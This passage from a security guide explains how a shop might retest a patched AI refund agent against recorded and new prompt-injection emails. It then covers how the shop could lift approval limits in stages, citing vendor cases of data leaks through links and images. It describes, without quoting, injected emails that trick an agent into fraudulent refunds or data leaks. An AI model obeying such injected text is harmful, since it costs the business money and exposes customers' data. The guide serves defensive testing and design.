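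The shop runs these tests on its test copy, with a dummy payment system. The approval step is off, but the other limits match those the shop plans to keep. Both model versions face the same recorded attacks, then a set of new variants from people who know how the application works. The shop retests the old version to get a baseline from the same week, in case the application or the provider's classifiers have changed since the original tests.

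The results might look like this, with each figure showing how many emails obtained a fraudulent refund:

| Attack emails | Old version, approval off | New version, approval off |
|---|---|---|
| 200 recorded attacks | 60 | 0 |
| 200 new variants | 58 | 50 |

In this example, the provider has blocked the recorded attacks but done little about the weakness behind them. If the shop had tested only those attacks, it would have removed a limit it still needed. The shop should also run the direct calls from its original report, without its own filters, because a filter can make an unchanged model look repaired.

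The shop can then repeat its comparison of savings and costs. Suppose approvals take an hour of staff time a day, which costs about $900 a month, and attackers make ten attempts a month, each costing the shop $400 if it succeeds. If about 30% of attempts succeed, as with the old version, approvals prevent about $1,200 of losses a month. If 50 of 200 test attacks succeed against the new version, a rate of 25%, approvals prevent about $1,000 a month and are still worth keeping.

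If none of the 200 new variants had succeeded, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 1.5%, and the expected loss without approvals would be at most about $60 a month. The shop could then lift the approval step even if attacks became ten times as common. But at 200 attempts a month, the loss could again exceed the cost of approvals, and attackers may well try more often once they learn that larger refunds are automatic.

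A successful test justifies restoring the function in stages. The shop might limit automatic refunds above $50 to five a day and raise the maximum amount every two weeks:

| Stage | Largest automatic refund | Most the shop could lose in a day from refunds above $50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $500 |
| 2 | $250 | $1,250 |
| 3 | $500 | $2,500 |

These stages limit the damage from a mistake and reveal ordinary faults, but two weeks without an incident are very little evidence that the model resists attacks. At ten attempts a month, about five would arrive in that time. If each had a 1.5% chance of success, the shop would see at least one success only about 7% of the time, so the evidence of resistance has to come from the tests.

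A developer can restore other functions to one group of users at a time. Microsoft's *Control image rendering and embedded URLs* describes a setting that lets administrators allow or block images and links for one environment or a group of them. When an agent's answer contains something the setting blocks, the user sees a short notice. The shop could similarly restore images on one staff member's console, as long as that console could initially access only invented orders.

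Staff should be able to restore the constraint quickly by changing a setting, without releasing new software. For refunds, this would return the automatic maximum to $50 and send larger requests to staff again. The approval screen has to keep working, and enough staff have to remember how to use it. The shop should practise the change before each stage and decide who can make the change at night. It can't rely on going back to the old model, because the provider may have retired it.

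After the last stage, the shop should keep the approval code and the attack emails. It can mark the record as lifted and add the test results that justified the decision. When the next model version arrives, the shop reruns the emails with approvals off and restores the approval step if the model fails.

### Temporary and permanent limits

Some people favour lifting limits as soon as the evidence supports it, since the limits inconvenience users every day. In *AI Assistant*, on a forum run by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, the user Menci complained that the assistant often tried to show images, even when Menci hadn't asked for a visual guide, and displayed a security notice instead. A developer could reduce that annoyance without lifting the limit by telling the model not to offer images. If the model still tried to show one, the code would block it.

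Another argument for lifting a limit is that old limits hide old assumptions. Engineers add exceptions, staff change jobs, and eventually nobody knows why an address is on the list. Salesforce's list, for example, still included a domain that had expired. But without the list, an attacker could have used any domain instead of paying $5 for the expired one. The case supports regular checks on exceptions more than it supports removing limits.

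Others would keep limits indefinitely because training a model against injections doesn't remove the whole class of flaw. According to Embrace The Red, no deterministic defence against prompt injection exists. Data leaks also continue despite better models. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) records one that Microsoft patched in August 2026. Salesforce has built its own restriction into newer software. Agentforce Coworker removes web addresses from its output by default until an administrator approves them, according to Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*.

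This is a good reason to keep some limit on what a successful injection can do, but not to keep every limit. A shop that kept every emergency rule would eventually block many customers to stop attacks that no longer work. GitHub expects that better models may eventually let it ask users for fewer confirmations, but for now it wants people to keep checking what the model does.

The choice depends mainly on whether the harm is reversible, how much legitimate use the limit prevents, and whether the limit still works when the attack or the model changes. For the shop's constraints, a successful repair might lead to these decisions:

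| Constraint | After a successful repair | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Special handling for emails in a particular script | Lift | It delays genuine customers and addresses one known attack |
| Staff approval of refunds up to $500 | Lift in stages, with daily caps | The shop can absorb the loss and return to approvals quickly |
| Page fetching switched off | Replace with code that gets parcel statuses from known couriers | Customers get their answers without the model choosing an address |
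| No images on the staff console | Keep | Staff lose little, and an image request could leak data |
| Lookups limited to the sender's own orders | Keep, with a confirmation link for second addresses | Nobody can undo a leak of another customer's details |

A provider may also decide never to repair the flaw. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* reports a case in which the vendor said that an existing feature, Workspace Trust, should deal with the problem. Workspace Trust opens unfamiliar projects in a restricted mode that disables the Copilot Chat extension, among other things. A developer who receives such an answer should plan for the restriction to be permanent.

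Temporary limits should have an end date, so that someone has to justify renewing them. Permanent limits need a date for rechecking their assumptions. Rechecking the shop's list of couriers means confirming who owns each domain, removing couriers the shop no longer uses, and checking that no other part of the business has started adding sites to the list.
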